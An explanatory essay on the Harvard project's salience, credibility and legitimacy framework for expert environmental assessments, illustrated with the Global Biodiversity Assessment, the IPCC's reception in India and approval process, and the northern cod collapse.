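# Salience, credibility and legitimacy: when expert assessments influence decisions

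## What did the Harvard project find, and what do its three terms mean?

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are three judgements that people make about expert advice before they let it affect a decision. An assessment is salient if its users think it is relevant to the choices they face, credible if they think it is technically sound, and legitimate if they think its producers worked fairly. The Global Environmental Assessment Project, a research programme at Harvard University from the mid-1990s to about 2001, developed the three terms into a framework. Its members wanted to know why some large scientific assessments of environmental problems change what governments, companies and farmers do, while others change almost nothing. They concluded that an assessment needs all three to influence decisions, and that scientists and their sponsors had mostly worked on credibility alone.

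The Global Biodiversity Assessment is an example of the kind of failure that puzzled the project's researchers. The United Nations Environment Programme presented it in November 1995 to the countries that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. It ran to more than 1,000 pages, and over 1,500 scientists had taken part. *From Science to Policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001) reports that reviewers were mostly positive and that many specialists accepted the assessment as the state of the art. Yet one of the participating scientists said that it "sank like a lead balloon". The delegates to the convention largely ignored it, national governments did not use it as a source-book, and some developing countries were hostile to it.

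### The project and its three books

The National Science Foundation's *FY 1995 Awards for Research Teams and Research Centers* lists the project as a team based at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. It had partners at Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and Duke universities and at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria. Each year the team was to recruit young researchers from the natural and social sciences and bring everyone together for a week in the summer.

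William Clark, a Harvard professor of science and public policy, directed the project, and Nancy Dickson was associate director. The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1999-2000* lists four others on the executive committee: Sheila Jasanoff and James McCarthy of Harvard, the political scientist Robert Keohane of Duke, and Jill Jäger, who headed an international programme on the human side of environmental change. In its first four years the project trained 31 fellows from 11 disciplines, each of whom wrote at least one research paper. They studied climate change, ozone depletion, cross-border air pollution and the safety of genetically modified organisms, following each issue over a decade or more. Clark had been one of the main participants in the Villach conference of the mid-1980s, a scientific meeting on climate change that a contributor to the project later counted among the influential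 assessments.

The project produced three edited books: Jasanoff and Martello's *Earthly Politics* (2004), Farrell and Jäger's *Assessments of Regional and Global Environmental Risks* (2006) and Mitchell, Clark and colleagues' *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006). *Earthly Politics* argues that global governance will have to make room for local differences even as distances shrink. *Assessments of Regional and Global Environmental Risks* examines the choices that designers of assessments face and finds no single design that suits every case. *Global Environmental Assessments* is about the influence of assessments and sets out the framework most fully.

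Its opening chapter, *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, by Clark, Mitchell and Cash, describes how little agreed theory the team had to start from. One school of thought treated policymakers as rational actors who weigh the costs and benefits of each option and always welcome better information. On that view an assessment is a report that answers clear questions. Another school held that policymakers are short of time and attention, settle for options that are good enough, and act when a problem and a solution happen to coincide in favourable circumstances. On this view an assessment is part of a long exchange in which even the questions have to be worked out. Scholars of international relations were more doubtful still, and many expected governments to distrust foreign information as an attempt to manipulate them.

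These views suggested where to look but included no specific hypothesis to test, so the team worked inductively. Researchers asked why some assessments in a set of cases seemed to matter a great deal and others very little, then compared the answers. Some started with an assessment and looked for its effects, while others started with possible users, such as farmers in Zimbabwe, and asked what information had reached them and whether they had acted on it.

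This choice of method limits what the cases can prove. Clark and colleagues wrote that they meant to explore propositions and leave hypothesis testing to later scholars. The three terms emerged from a first round of cases. The researchers then went back to those cases to look for salience, credibility and legitimacy more systematically, and added some new cases on local decisions. The framework is likely to fit the cases that helped produce it, so an independent test has to come from elsewhere.

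### What counts as an assessment, and as influence

The team defined an assessment as a formal effort to gather selected knowledge and publish it in a form that decision makers can use. "Formal" means that an outsider can easily identify the products, the participants and the authority behind them. "Selected knowledge" can come from new research or a review of existing work, and the definition does not specify which kinds of expertise to include. Confidential advice to a minister does not count because it is not published, and the team suspected that very different factors decide whether private advice has any effect. The decision makers may work in government, companies, laboratories or campaigning organizations.

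The team called an assessment "global" if the problem had causes or consequences in more than one country, or if the participants came from more than one. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization established in 1988, according to the US Social Science Research Council (SSRC) in a history of its own environmental programme. The IPCC's scientists assess research on climate change, its impacts and the options for responding to it, and its member governments approve the summaries.

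Influence was harder to define. The team began with a narrow definition, in which an assessment has influence if governments and other actors adopt policies or behaviour that they would not have adopted without it. But earlier comparative research on environmental risks had already shown that effects can be indirect and can take many years. Suppose an assessment persuades a ministry to hire a few climate specialists, and ten years later those specialists draft a law. A researcher who looks only for new laws in the year after publication will record no influence.

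The team therefore looked for changes in a whole "issue domain", a term from the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith. An issue domain is an arena in which people try to deal with a common concern about which they hold different beliefs and want different policies. Clark and colleagues list its elements as follows:

- the participants, with their goals, interests, beliefs, strategies and resources;
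- the institutions that enable or restrict dealings between the participants;
- the framing of the issue, the language of the debate and the agenda;
- the policies and the behaviour of those involved;
- the state of the environment and its effects on people.

To find an assessment's influence, a researcher compares the domain before and after the assessment, then tries to separate the changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway. An election, a new technology or an oil spill can also alter every item on the list.

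Cash and Clark give examples at several of these points. European assessments supported the measures that reduced acid damage to lakes and forests. A panel on ozone trends led companies to change their approach to the regulation of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Villach assessment moved the greenhouse effect from the scientific agenda to the political one. An assessment can also add policy options, reveal what scientists still need to find out, or build a community of researchers who keep working together.

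The wider definition covers real effects that the narrow one misses, but it gives a researcher so many places to look that she will nearly always find that something changed. The longer she waits, the more rival explanations there are. Cash and Clark concede that the link between ideas and action is notoriously difficult to document. A claim that an assessment "had influence" is much more convincing when the researcher identifies the element that changed and gives a reason to think that the assessment changed it.

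### Two discoveries halfway through

At first the team expected a report's influence to depend on its contents and on the ties between the experts who wrote it and the officials who used it. The team was particularly interested in how institutions make their findings believable. A review of the first round of cases contradicted both expectations.

Clark and colleagues concluded that the report was the wrong thing to study in almost every case. They came to see an assessment as a social process in which scientists, policymakers and other interested people gather and analyse data, explain, argue and learn from one another, both before and after publication. This process affects how people receive the report, and it also influences participants directly. Someone who has spent two years arguing about emission figures with colleagues from other countries may change her mind during the argument,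 whatever the final text contains.

Most people whom an assessment might help never see the document. Cash and Clark note that few farmers are likely to read a complete IPCC report. Farmers learn about the climate from agricultural advisers, local universities, seed companies and local media, whom they have come to trust on other matters. Those sources have trusted sources of their own, which may in turn rely on the IPCC. Cash and Clark also expect identical findings to affect policy differently depending on whether they came from an independent research institute, the IPCC, the US Department of Energy or Greenpeace.

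The project's cases also suggested that potential users must find an assessment salient and legitimate as well as credible, and that it has to reach some minimum level on all three. Until then, according to *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), credibility had been "the assumed currency" of scientists who do research for policy. In the extreme version of this model, scientists work in isolation from politics, peer-review each other's results, and then deliver a report. The founders of the IPCC also gave priority to credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants.

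None of the three ideas was new. Scholars of policy advice had long noted a problem of salience, in which analysts complain that nobody listens to them and policymakers complain that they hear little worth listening to. A large literature dealt with data, methods and peer review, and another with public distrust of experts. The project's contribution was to treat the three ideas as connected. Cash and Clark called the result "little more than formalized common sense", but defended it by pointing to the disturbingly high share of assessments that had no effect, which suggested that the people who organized assessments were not acting on that common sense.

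### The three terms

**Salience** is the relevance of information to the choices a user makes, or to choices that affect her. An assessment of a very important matter can therefore lack salience for a particular reader. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will come, which she cannot learn from a forecast of the season's total rainfall, however accurate. Cash and colleagues add that she may need to know which plants tolerate drought or flood. Information can lack salience because it arrives too early or too late, is too broad or too narrow in scope, or describes a continent when the user manages a valley. Scientists often cause the problem by choosing questions that they find interesting and tractable but that have no bearing on anyone's decision.

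**Credibility** is a user's judgement that information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Most users cannot check this themselves. A farmer cannot rerun a climate model, and neither can a member of parliament. So they judge "by proxy", looking at how the work was done, who took part, and which organizations support it. They discount results if they believe that interests rather than evidence decided them. They trust the whole assessment more if a respected person took part, or if the organizations behind it have been right before.

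After several seasons, the farmer can check the forecasts more directly by comparing them with the rain that fell. This works well for a seasonal forecast but badly for a warning about the end of the century, for which users have to rely on proxies for much longer. Credibility is also hard to establish when experts disagree openly, because people who dislike the conclusions will draw attention to the disagreement.

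**Legitimacy** is a user's judgement that the process behind the information was unbiased and fair, and that it respected the values, interests and circumstances of the people concerned. For example, suppose two groups of farmers depend on a river, but only the upstream farmers had a say in which uses of the water a study examined. The downstream farmers may accept every measurement in the study and still reject it. Someone always has to choose which problems and solutions an assessment will consider, and those choices favour some people over others even when each calculation is correct.

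Clark and colleagues connect this with a change in the standing of science. Experts can no longer count on the kind of reverence people once gave to religion and royalty. They have to earn a "civil" legitimacy, which rests on free agreement among the affected parties about the rules for producing and using knowledge.

Credibility and legitimacy are easier to define separately than to tell apart in an interview. Credibility concerns whether the findings are sound, and legitimacy concerns whether the producers treated people fairly. But users judge both on much the same evidence: who took part, who chose them, and how the experts reviewed the results. A delegate who complains that an assessment had no African authors may mean that it probably gets Africa wrong, that Africans deserved a voice, or both. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that the three attributes are not mutually exclusive. Anyone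 who wants to measure credibility and legitimacy separately has to ask questions that distinguish complaints about accuracy from complaints about fairness.

The 2002 definitions have remained in use. *From regional climate models to usable information*, a later article on climate modelling, uses all three and treats information as usable if it is salient, credible and legitimate enough. Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, asked whether the model could still help in a time of digital media, stronger demands for equity and "post-truth" politics, and tentatively concluded that it could.

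### One scientist, two scientists, two decision makers

Cash and colleagues use a thought experiment to show where each of the three problems comes from. They add one kind of person at each stage, and call the stages caricatures.

A single scientist who supplies knowledge to a single decision maker faces the problem of salience, because what the scientist considers relevant may be of no use to the decision maker. They work in different institutions, each with its own rules and habits, so the scientist has to find out what to ask. Unless the two communicate, the answer has little chance of fitting the decision.

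A second scientist, perhaps from another discipline or another part of the world, may offer the decision maker different information and a conflicting recommendation. If both scientists' advice is equally relevant to her question, salience doesn't help her choose between them. She needs a reason to believe one over the other, so the more credible expert is more likely to influence the decision.

Legitimacy becomes an issue when there is a second decision maker who wants different things from the first. Both then care how the experts frame the problem, whose concerns get onto the research agenda and which options the experts examine. A process that seems fair to one may seem rigged to the other, and either may then refuse to use the information, even if it is relevant and well supported.

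The sequence is a teaching device. Real cases involve many experts, decision makers and issues at once, so all three problems arise together and affect each other. Even in the first stage, the lone decision maker might doubt the lone scientist's competence or suspect that the scientist has a stake in the answer. Adding people makes these problems unavoidable. When two experts openly disagree, the decision maker has to judge their credibility, and when two decision makers have opposed interests, someone has to defend the fairness of the process.

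### Whose judgement?

The thought experiment also shows why the team treated salience, credibility and legitimacy as attributions, judgements that each user makes by her own standards, rather than as properties of an assessment, like its length. Cash and colleagues mention the US Congress, farmers in Zimbabwe and fishers in Nova Scotia as audiences that would judge differently. According to Clark, Mitchell and colleagues' *Information as Influence*, these attributions determine whether each audience changes its thoughts, decisions and behaviour.

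Whether an assessment is salient, credible or legitimate therefore depends on who is judging it. Many specialists found the Global Biodiversity Assessment highly credible, but it had little salience for the delegates to the convention. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. They were questioning its legitimacy, while a participant from a rich country could look at the same list of authors and see nothing wrong.

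Part of the difference lies in the users' own situations, where Cash and Clark single out three characteristics. Users differ in their interest in what the scientists tell them. They differ in capacity, since some countries and groups lack the money or trained staff to follow a long and technical process, let alone take part in it. They also differ in openness, which is how far decision makers in a society are exposed and receptive to several channels of information that might reinforce the same findings. An organizer of an assessment can influence interest by agreeing on questions with users in advance, and capacity by paying for participation and training, but has little influence over openness.

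However, people are more inclined to find information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do. A good reputation with one audience can therefore help an assessment with the next, and a bad one can presumably spread the same way.

### How firmly the team held its conclusions

Clark and colleagues sorted their conclusions by strength, and evidence from most of the cases supported five of them. First, assessments differ in the kind of influence they have as well as the amount. Second, influence varies between audiences, depending on how each audience relates to the assessment. Third, that relationship is reflected in the three attributions. Fourth, influential assessments involve their users in producing the knowledge, which the team called coproduction. Fifth, success depends on building people's capacity to contribute to and understand an assessment. The team thought these propositions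 were clear enough for other scholars to test, and offered them more cautiously as a guide to practice.

A second group of ideas rested on one or two cases each, and Clark and colleagues called the evidence for them "tantalizing but anecdotal". These included the ideas that the three attributions are particularly hard to carry over from the global level to the local one, that an assessment's influence depends on competing information, and that organizers can learn to do better over time. Practitioners were advised to attend to the process more than to the report, work on salience and legitimacy as well as credibility, plan for several audiences, involve users through existing networks, and allow time for influence to develop.

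The team made a weaker and a stronger version of its central claim. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, makes the weaker one: efforts to put science to use are more likely to be effective when they manage the boundaries between knowledge and action in ways that raise salience, credibility and legitimacy together. The 2006 book makes the stronger one, that a sufficient level of all three appeared to be necessary for influence, though not a guarantee of it. A single influential assessment that its users found irrelevant, unsound or unfair would count against the stronger claim but would not refute the weaker one.

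## Can an assessment succeed if one of the three is missing?

The Harvard team concluded that an assessment probably cannot succeed if one of the three is missing. Clark and colleagues wrote that reaching critical thresholds of salience, credibility and legitimacy "appeared to be a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for influence. If a user judges an assessment to be below the threshold on one attribute, she will reject or ignore it, however well it does on the other two. An assessment that reaches all three thresholds may still change nothing, for instance because the government that asked for it loses an election.

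According to Cash and colleagues, the minimum varies from issue to issue, between parts of the same advisory system, and over time. They give the example of the US National Assessment of Climate Change. Its organizers began with regional groups of interested people, who helped set the agenda, because salience and legitimacy mattered most at that point. Expert analysis came later, when credibility mattered more.

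Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist but not where they lie, which makes the claim hard to use for forecasting. If the only evidence that an assessment fell below the threshold is that it failed, a researcher can explain every failure that way, and critics have charged that nothing could refute the framework.

### Why a good average is not enough

An example with invented numbers shows how a threshold differs from a total score. Suppose a ministry rates two assessments from 0 to 10 on salience, credibility and legitimacy, and ignores any assessment that scores below 4 on any of them.

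| | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Average | At least 4 on all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Assessment B | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | No |

If only the total mattered, the ministry would treat the two alike. Under the threshold rule it may use A but will ignore B.

The rule also implies that the organizers of B should work on its legitimacy next, since two more points there would do more good than any amount of extra credibility. If they paid for another round of peer review and raised its credibility to 10, the average would rise to 6.7, but the ministry would still ignore the assessment. A different ministry, whose own scientists had helped write B, might have given it 7 for legitimacy and used it unchanged.

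### The Global Biodiversity Assessment

The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience for the delegates to the biodiversity convention, and its organizers had deliberately kept their distance from them. According to Cash and Clark, the UN Environment Programme and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, organized and paid for the work outside the convention. The organizers hoped that independence would protect the science in a field with high political stakes, and they took great care over peer review. Authors from more than 80 countries wrote thirteen chapters on subjects such as the distribution of species and the management of ecosystems.

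But the members of the convention had not agreed that they wanted such a document. Work on it began between their first and second conferences, when they were deeply divided over the role of a scientific assessment and some rejected any assessment from outside. Cash and Clark contrast this with the 1985 ozone assessment, which appeared when the main parties were looking for an authoritative account, and with the IPCC, which governments had requested. One reviewer complained that the biodiversity assessment gave too much attention to "issues of no relevance whatsoever to local, national, or international policy". The assessment also had little to offer a country that wanted to know how exposed it was to species loss and how well it could respond.

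The assessment also had a legitimacy problem. Another critic said, "The scientific community just decided we needed this and did it," a complaint about who had the right to start the work. The hostility of some developing countries may have had a similar source. Because the delegates had at least two reasons to ignore the assessment, the case cannot show that low salience alone would have made the assessment fail. It better supports the more modest conclusion that high credibility does not make up for low salience or legitimacy.

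The assessment was a single exercise with no second edition planned, so nobody could fix its problems after publication. The later Millennium Ecosystem Assessment (2001 to 2005) covered local and national conditions as well as global ones. A standing body followed in 2012, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, which *Knowing like a global expert organization* compares with the IPCC. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025), which examines what a planned panel on drug-resistant infections could learn, says the IPCC was a model for the platform. Member governments decide which reports the IPCC produces and approve their outlines, so the main users have a say in the questions before writing starts.

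### The early IPCC and its reception in India

The IPCC had a clear request from governments, but its legitimacy was weak at first among participants from developing countries, who saw too few of their own scientists in it. Cash and colleagues argue that people in these countries may disregard even an assessment they find relevant and technically sound if they believe it left out their concerns.

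In *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, Frank Biermann, a political scientist who worked with the Harvard project, finds that the IPCC and similar bodies had some influence on Indian policy, but not much. He says this was because global environmental problems were low on the national agenda, India had little independent capacity to study them, and few experts from developing countries took part in the assessments.

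The shortage of experts is a problem of legitimacy, and the low place on the agenda is a problem of salience. The lack of research capacity may harm both credibility and salience, because a government without its own specialists will struggle to check a global assessment or to work out what it means for Indian farmers and coasts. Since all these conditions were present in India together, we cannot tell from the study whether more Indian authors alone would have made much difference. To address all three problems, Biermann proposed more attention to the economic and social circumstances of developing countries, more of their experts, and more research capacity at home. He also preferred permanent bodies that can adapt, such as the IPCC, to a "one-shot effort" like the Global Biodiversity Assessment.

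The IPCC has since changed its rules and its membership. Hughes reports that each of its three working groups now has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and that the lead authors who run each chapter are paired the same way. A trust fund pays for eligible delegates and experts to travel. The selection criteria quoted in *Participant Diversity* require at least one expert from a developing country, and normally two or more.

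The IPCC has been slow to broaden its author lists. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, found that 42% of the authors on several recent IPCC reports came from Europe. Less than a third came from Africa, Asia and Latin America, where more than three-quarters of the world's people live. For the seventh round of reports, due by 2029, the IPCC selected more than 660 scientists from 90 countries. Carbon Brief (2025), a climate news site, found that a record 42% of them work at institutions in the global south and that half are citizens of countries there. At least 8% must therefore be southern citizens who work in the north. A delegate who wants her region's interests represented may count them as southern authors, but one who wants people with local knowledge may not.

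Equal numbers would not give authors equal power. Hughes points out that the technical staff of a working group have nearly always been based at the institution of the developed-country co-chair, whose research networks then dominated the report. Authors receive no pay for their time, and some lack access to journals or a reliable internet connection. The literature they assess also has gaps. The Intercept (2022) reported that the journal *Nature* was charging about $11,000 to publish an open-access article, as much as scientists at many African institutions earn in a year. An IPCC author from such an institution may find few published studies of her own region to cite, even if she takes part in every meeting.

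India has also been among the governments that resisted a faster timetable for the seventh round. The European Union and Japan wanted the reports ready for a 2028 review of the Paris climate agreement, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. One observer told CarbonCopy that a shorter schedule worried governments with small teams, where the same experts often have to both write and review. Those governments would have less time to check the findings before approving the summaries line by line.

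### Northern cod

Northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and Labrador in eastern Canada, were once one of the world's richest fish stocks. Government scientists estimated the size of the stock and calculated how much the fleet could catch each year without endangering it. They relied partly on the catch per unit of effort, such as the tonnes a trawler takes in an hour, reasoning that the same effort brings in less when fish become scarce.

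This measure can mislead when the fish gather in one place. Suppose a trawler takes ten tonnes an hour from a stock spread over a wide area. If half the fish disappear and the rest crowd into half the area, a trawler that finds them will still take ten tonnes an hour. The Northern Cod Review Panel reported to the government in 1990 that powerful trawlers had been able since the mid-twentieth century to exploit the dense groups of cod that gathered offshore to spawn. By the late 1980s, according to Oceans North's *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019), the offshore fleet still had good catch rates but was fishing a smaller area further south.

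By contrast, inshore fishers, who used traps and nets near the coast, reported that catch rates fell by 40% with traps and 75% with gillnets between 1980 and 1991 (Hutchings and Ferguson 2000, *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*). Fishers were using larger traps and leaving their nets in the water for longer, which should have raised catch rates, so the decline in fish may have been even worse. But unreported catches may have trebled over the same period, which would make the reported decline look too steep. Scientists would have had to correct for both to use the inshore records.

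Cash and colleagues explain that the assessment's calculations included catch rates from the offshore fleet but had no equivalent way to account for falling catches inshore. Inshore fishers questioned the accuracy of the results, but one of their main complaints was that the process was unfair because it considered only what the offshore fleet saw.

Inshore fishers also distrusted the people in charge. Before 1972 most fisheries research had come from the Fisheries Research Board, which was politically independent. The government dissolved the board in 1979, when it created the Department of Fisheries and Oceans (Hutchings et al., *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*). The committee that advised on cod now belonged to the department that managed the fishery, and the fishers suspected that it was open to the same political pressure as the department.

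Opponents challenged the assessments in 1986. *Territorialization, the Mobilization of Bias and the Collapse of the Northern Cod* argues that DFO's institutions and ways of thinking worked against the challengers by admitting some issues and people and excluding others. In the late 1980s, DFO told the industry in its newsletter, *FO'C'SLE*, that a task group on the inshore fishery and the department's own scientists had reached "remarkably similar" conclusions. Both believed the stock had grown five-fold since 1976.

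The fisheries minister banned fishing for northern cod on 2 July 1992 (Probe International, *Unnatural Disaster*, 2000). Hutchings and his co-authors write that the mass of spawning cod had by then fallen nearly 100-fold.

The department later replaced its closed procedure with a Regional Assessment Process, which is more transparent and admits a wider range of people. Cash and colleagues say that early interviews suggested the change had improved both legitimacy and credibility. That evidence is thin, and the reform came too late to inform decisions about how much cod to catch in the 1980s.

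### Whose threshold?

Newfoundland's cod assessments fell below the threshold of legitimacy for inshore fishers, but managers still relied on them. Frank Alcock's study for the Harvard project, *Embeddedness and Influence*, compares Newfoundland with New England. Decision makers in New England ignored pessimistic assessments, while Newfoundland's more optimistic assessments misled the decision makers who relied on them.

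Cash and colleagues write that scientific advice works only if it reaches all three thresholds "with multiple audiences simultaneously". The cod case is a counterexample if those audiences include every group with a serious stake in the outcome.

The claim still holds if each audience has its own threshold. Cash and colleagues note that managers are more likely to accept scientific advice as relevant, sound and fair when they work closely with the scientists, but this closeness can make outsiders suspicious. The Newfoundland managers probably saw nothing wrong with a committee inside their own department. Inshore fishers saw a problem, but they did not set the catch limits. An assessment's influence on a decision therefore depends on which audience makes the decision and whether anyone else can block it.

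The early IPCC fits this reading. Hughes describes how its first report, in 1990, became the basis for negotiations on a climate convention. Yet at about that time, participants from developing countries were questioning the fairness of the process. The Global Biodiversity Assessment did not have similar influence, because the delegates who would have had to act on it found it irrelevant.

The cod assessments can count as influential even though they led to bad decisions. The Harvard team defined influence as the changes an assessment causes, which includes changes for the worse, so an assessment that persuades a minister to allow too much fishing has had influence. A defender of the stricter claim could still argue that the cod assessments were not effective because they failed to protect the fish, and Alcock does treat both of his cases as failures in that sense.

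A more serious doubt is whether the science influenced the managers at all. Chisholm argues in *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse* that weak science was useful to the federal government because it justified policies that politicians already wanted. The last years before the ban offer some support for this view. Oceans North reports that the department's own surveys showed dramatic drops from 1987 onwards, that two expert panels recommended serious cuts in the catch, and that most of this advice was ignored. If managers followed optimistic advice and disregarded pessimistic advice from much the same sources, their own goals may explain their decisions better than their opinion of the scientists does. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know what catch limits the ministers would have set without the optimistic assessments.

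## Why can strengthening one of the three weaken another?

Strengthening an assessment on one attribute may weaken it on another. Suppose the scientists on a river study invite ministry officials to help choose the questions. The officials know which decisions are coming up, so the study becomes more salient. But it may lose credibility with other scientists, who suspect that the officials also influenced the answers, and legitimacy with farmers who distrust the ministry and think it has rigged the study.

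Cash and colleagues examined these side effects for each pair of attributes and found that each attempt to raise one could harm or help the other two.

| Attempt to raise | Effect on | How it can harm | How it can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Credibility | Contact with decision makers makes the science look political | Local people supply knowledge of the place that outside experts lack |
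| Salience | Legitimacy | Some participants object to the newcomers | More decision makers have a say and can see how the work proceeds |
| Credibility | Salience | Scientists isolate themselves and lose touch with users' questions | Experts from other disciplines ask different questions |
| Credibility | Legitimacy | Organizers keep out decision makers, sceptics and unconventional experts | Organizers admit experts from groups they had left out |
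| Legitimacy | Salience | New participants reframe the issue, and the results no longer fit the original users' decisions | New participants include decision makers, who bring their own questions |
| Legitimacy | Credibility | Wide representation makes the science look political | Other kinds of knowledge make the findings more accurate |

Since every row has both a harm and a benefit, an organizer cannot tell from the table which to expect. Most of the entries depend on whom the organizer includes. A Kenyan hydrologist who joins a team of Europeans might raise all three attributes among Kenyan users, while a minister's adviser might raise salience but lower credibility and legitimacy. Cash and colleagues admitted that they had not found a formula for balancing the three. They claimed only that people who deliberately try to balance them are more likely to influence action than people who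 ignore the problem.

### Who takes part

In March 2001 the Harvard project and the European Environment Agency, which reports on the environment to the European Union, brought 30 practitioners and scholars to Copenhagen to discuss how to design assessments. Eckley writes in *Designing effective assessments*, her account of the workshop, that the participants' experience contradicted the common assumption that more participation is always better.

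One reason is that salience and legitimacy call for different kinds of participation. Users tended to find an assessment salient only if they had taken a substantial part in it. Legitimacy took much less, and in several cases a country only had to attend a meeting or have a name on the author list. The IPCC gained legitimacy in developing countries by including their scientists as co-authors of every chapter, though some did little to shape the text. Scientists from the United States and Britain did most of the work on a series of ozone assessments, but other countries accepted the results because two UN bodies had reviewed and issued them.

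An organizer with a fixed budget has to choose between legitimacy and salience. Paying for fifty delegations to attend a meeting would probably do more for legitimacy, while training ten of them to argue about the findings would do more for salience. Legitimacy that depends on listing a government's scientist as a participant may also be fragile, since the government could withdraw its support if it learned that the scientist had no influence.

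The Agency had run into a similar problem with its 1999 assessment of Europe's environment. It set up a steering committee with the European Commission, its main client, and worked less with the member states. The report was salient to the Commission, but Eckley notes "unforeseen effects" on how the member states received it.

### How closely scientists and officials work

At the US National Academy of Sciences, policymakers set the task and then have no influence over the proceedings. The scientists answer mainly to other scientists, which protects their credibility but gives them little reason to stay with the questions that officials care about. Under the European convention on cross-border air pollution, by contrast, scientists and negotiators talk so often that, according to Eckley, it can be hard to tell them apart. The negotiators get answers to their current questions, and they still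 find scientists who work for government regulators credible.

Eckley doubts that the air pollution convention and the IPCC could have used each other's methods. Climate change was so controversial that few people would have believed government scientists. European governments had been dealing with air pollution for over 20 years and would have found the IPCC's procedures cumbersome. The northern cod committee, which sat inside the department that managed the fishery, had close ties to government, as the air pollution convention did, but faced far more distrust.

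Policy recommendations raise the same difficulty. Scientists may add them so that their findings do not seem irrelevant, but policymakers may then feel that the scientists are intruding on their role. Workshop participants discussed an Agency report on chemicals whose last chapter proposed a new approach to managing them. They did not agree on whether the chance to shape the debate justified the chapter, because some feared that it would discredit the scientific findings. One compromise is to assess the effects of options that policymakers are already considering, without recommending one.

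### Dissent and uncertainty

Experts can protect their credibility by leaving out whatever they disagree about. The ozone assessments covered stratospheric chlorine, on which the experts could establish a clear consensus, and left out the effects and risks of ozone loss. A wider scope makes consensus harder to maintain. It can also combine a mature science such as atmospheric physics with a much younger field such as scenario analysis. Critics may then judge the scenarios by the standards of physics, and their objections can discredit the whole assessment.

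Experts may narrow an assessment's scope to protect its credibility, but this can leave out what a decision maker needs. One European assessment found that measures against acid pollution looked much more expensive when the analysis ignored their climate benefits. Experts who leave out too much may also get the explanation wrong and lose credibility as a result. The IPCC has tried to report uncertainty openly by tying words such as "likely" to numerical ranges of probability.

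Including every point of view also has drawbacks. Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, cite Girod and co-authors' study of the IPCC's emissions scenarios. The IPCC had explored many conflicting views of the future for the sake of legitimacy, which left it with a large number of complicated storylines. Girod and co-authors argued that fewer, simpler scenarios would have been more relevant and credible, but less legitimate because they would have excluded some less typical views.

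### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC gives governments their greatest power over the text at the end of the process. After two stages of review, the scientists finish a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments accept the long report as a whole but have to discuss and agree on the summary line by line, which the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* calls "approval".

*Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) describes the approval sessions as intense five-day meetings. Delegates question whether a sentence is clear, states the right level of certainty, or tells governments what to do. The scientists who drafted the summary help answer these questions. About 120 of the 195 member governments usually attend IPCC plenary meetings, but only about 40 take an active part. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among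 the most active.

The IPCC gains acceptance by having governments approve its reports. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the procedure, quotes Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, telling governments in 2009 that they had approved the report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". A minister cannot easily dismiss a finding as the opinion of foreign scientists if her own delegation agreed to the wording. This matters because the summary is the most widely circulated part of a report, and according to *The Politics of Approval* its sentences appear in ministers' speeches and the press. Hughes and colleagues add that officials learn the science as they comment on the drafts.

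The procedure takes time, and long sessions can disadvantage the countries whose trust the IPCC most needs. When a session overruns, developing-country delegates whose travel the IPCC has paid for may have to leave before the end. They then miss the final bargaining over a text that their governments are supposed to regard as their own.

It also takes away some of the scientists' independence. Governments work by consensus, so the meeting has to accommodate any objection that a delegation presses hard enough. The scientists, though, decide whether a government's proposed change is scientifically correct, according to the Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. This should keep false sentences out, but it helps less when a government wants to remove a true one. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the summary of the latest Synthesis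 Report to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear.

Environmental and business groups could speak during IPCC approval sessions until 1995, when observers saw an American industry group working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to slow the meeting down. The IPCC then curtailed the role of outside groups, which protected the work from lobbying but made the process less open. Some experts whom Hughes and colleagues consulted would go further and leave line-by-line approval out of any new panel. They thought governments that had approved a report's outline and reviewed its drafts would support it, and that scientists could then make the final decisions on the text.

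### The dispute over the timetable

Since 2024 the need for consensus has also held up the timetable for the seventh round of reports, because governments cannot agree whether all three reports should appear in time for the 2028 climate review. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have joined India among the countries pushing hardest to wait until after the review to publish the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions. An envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty". In October 2026 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended a meeting in Addis Ababa, the sixth in a row at which governments had failed to agree on the timetable.

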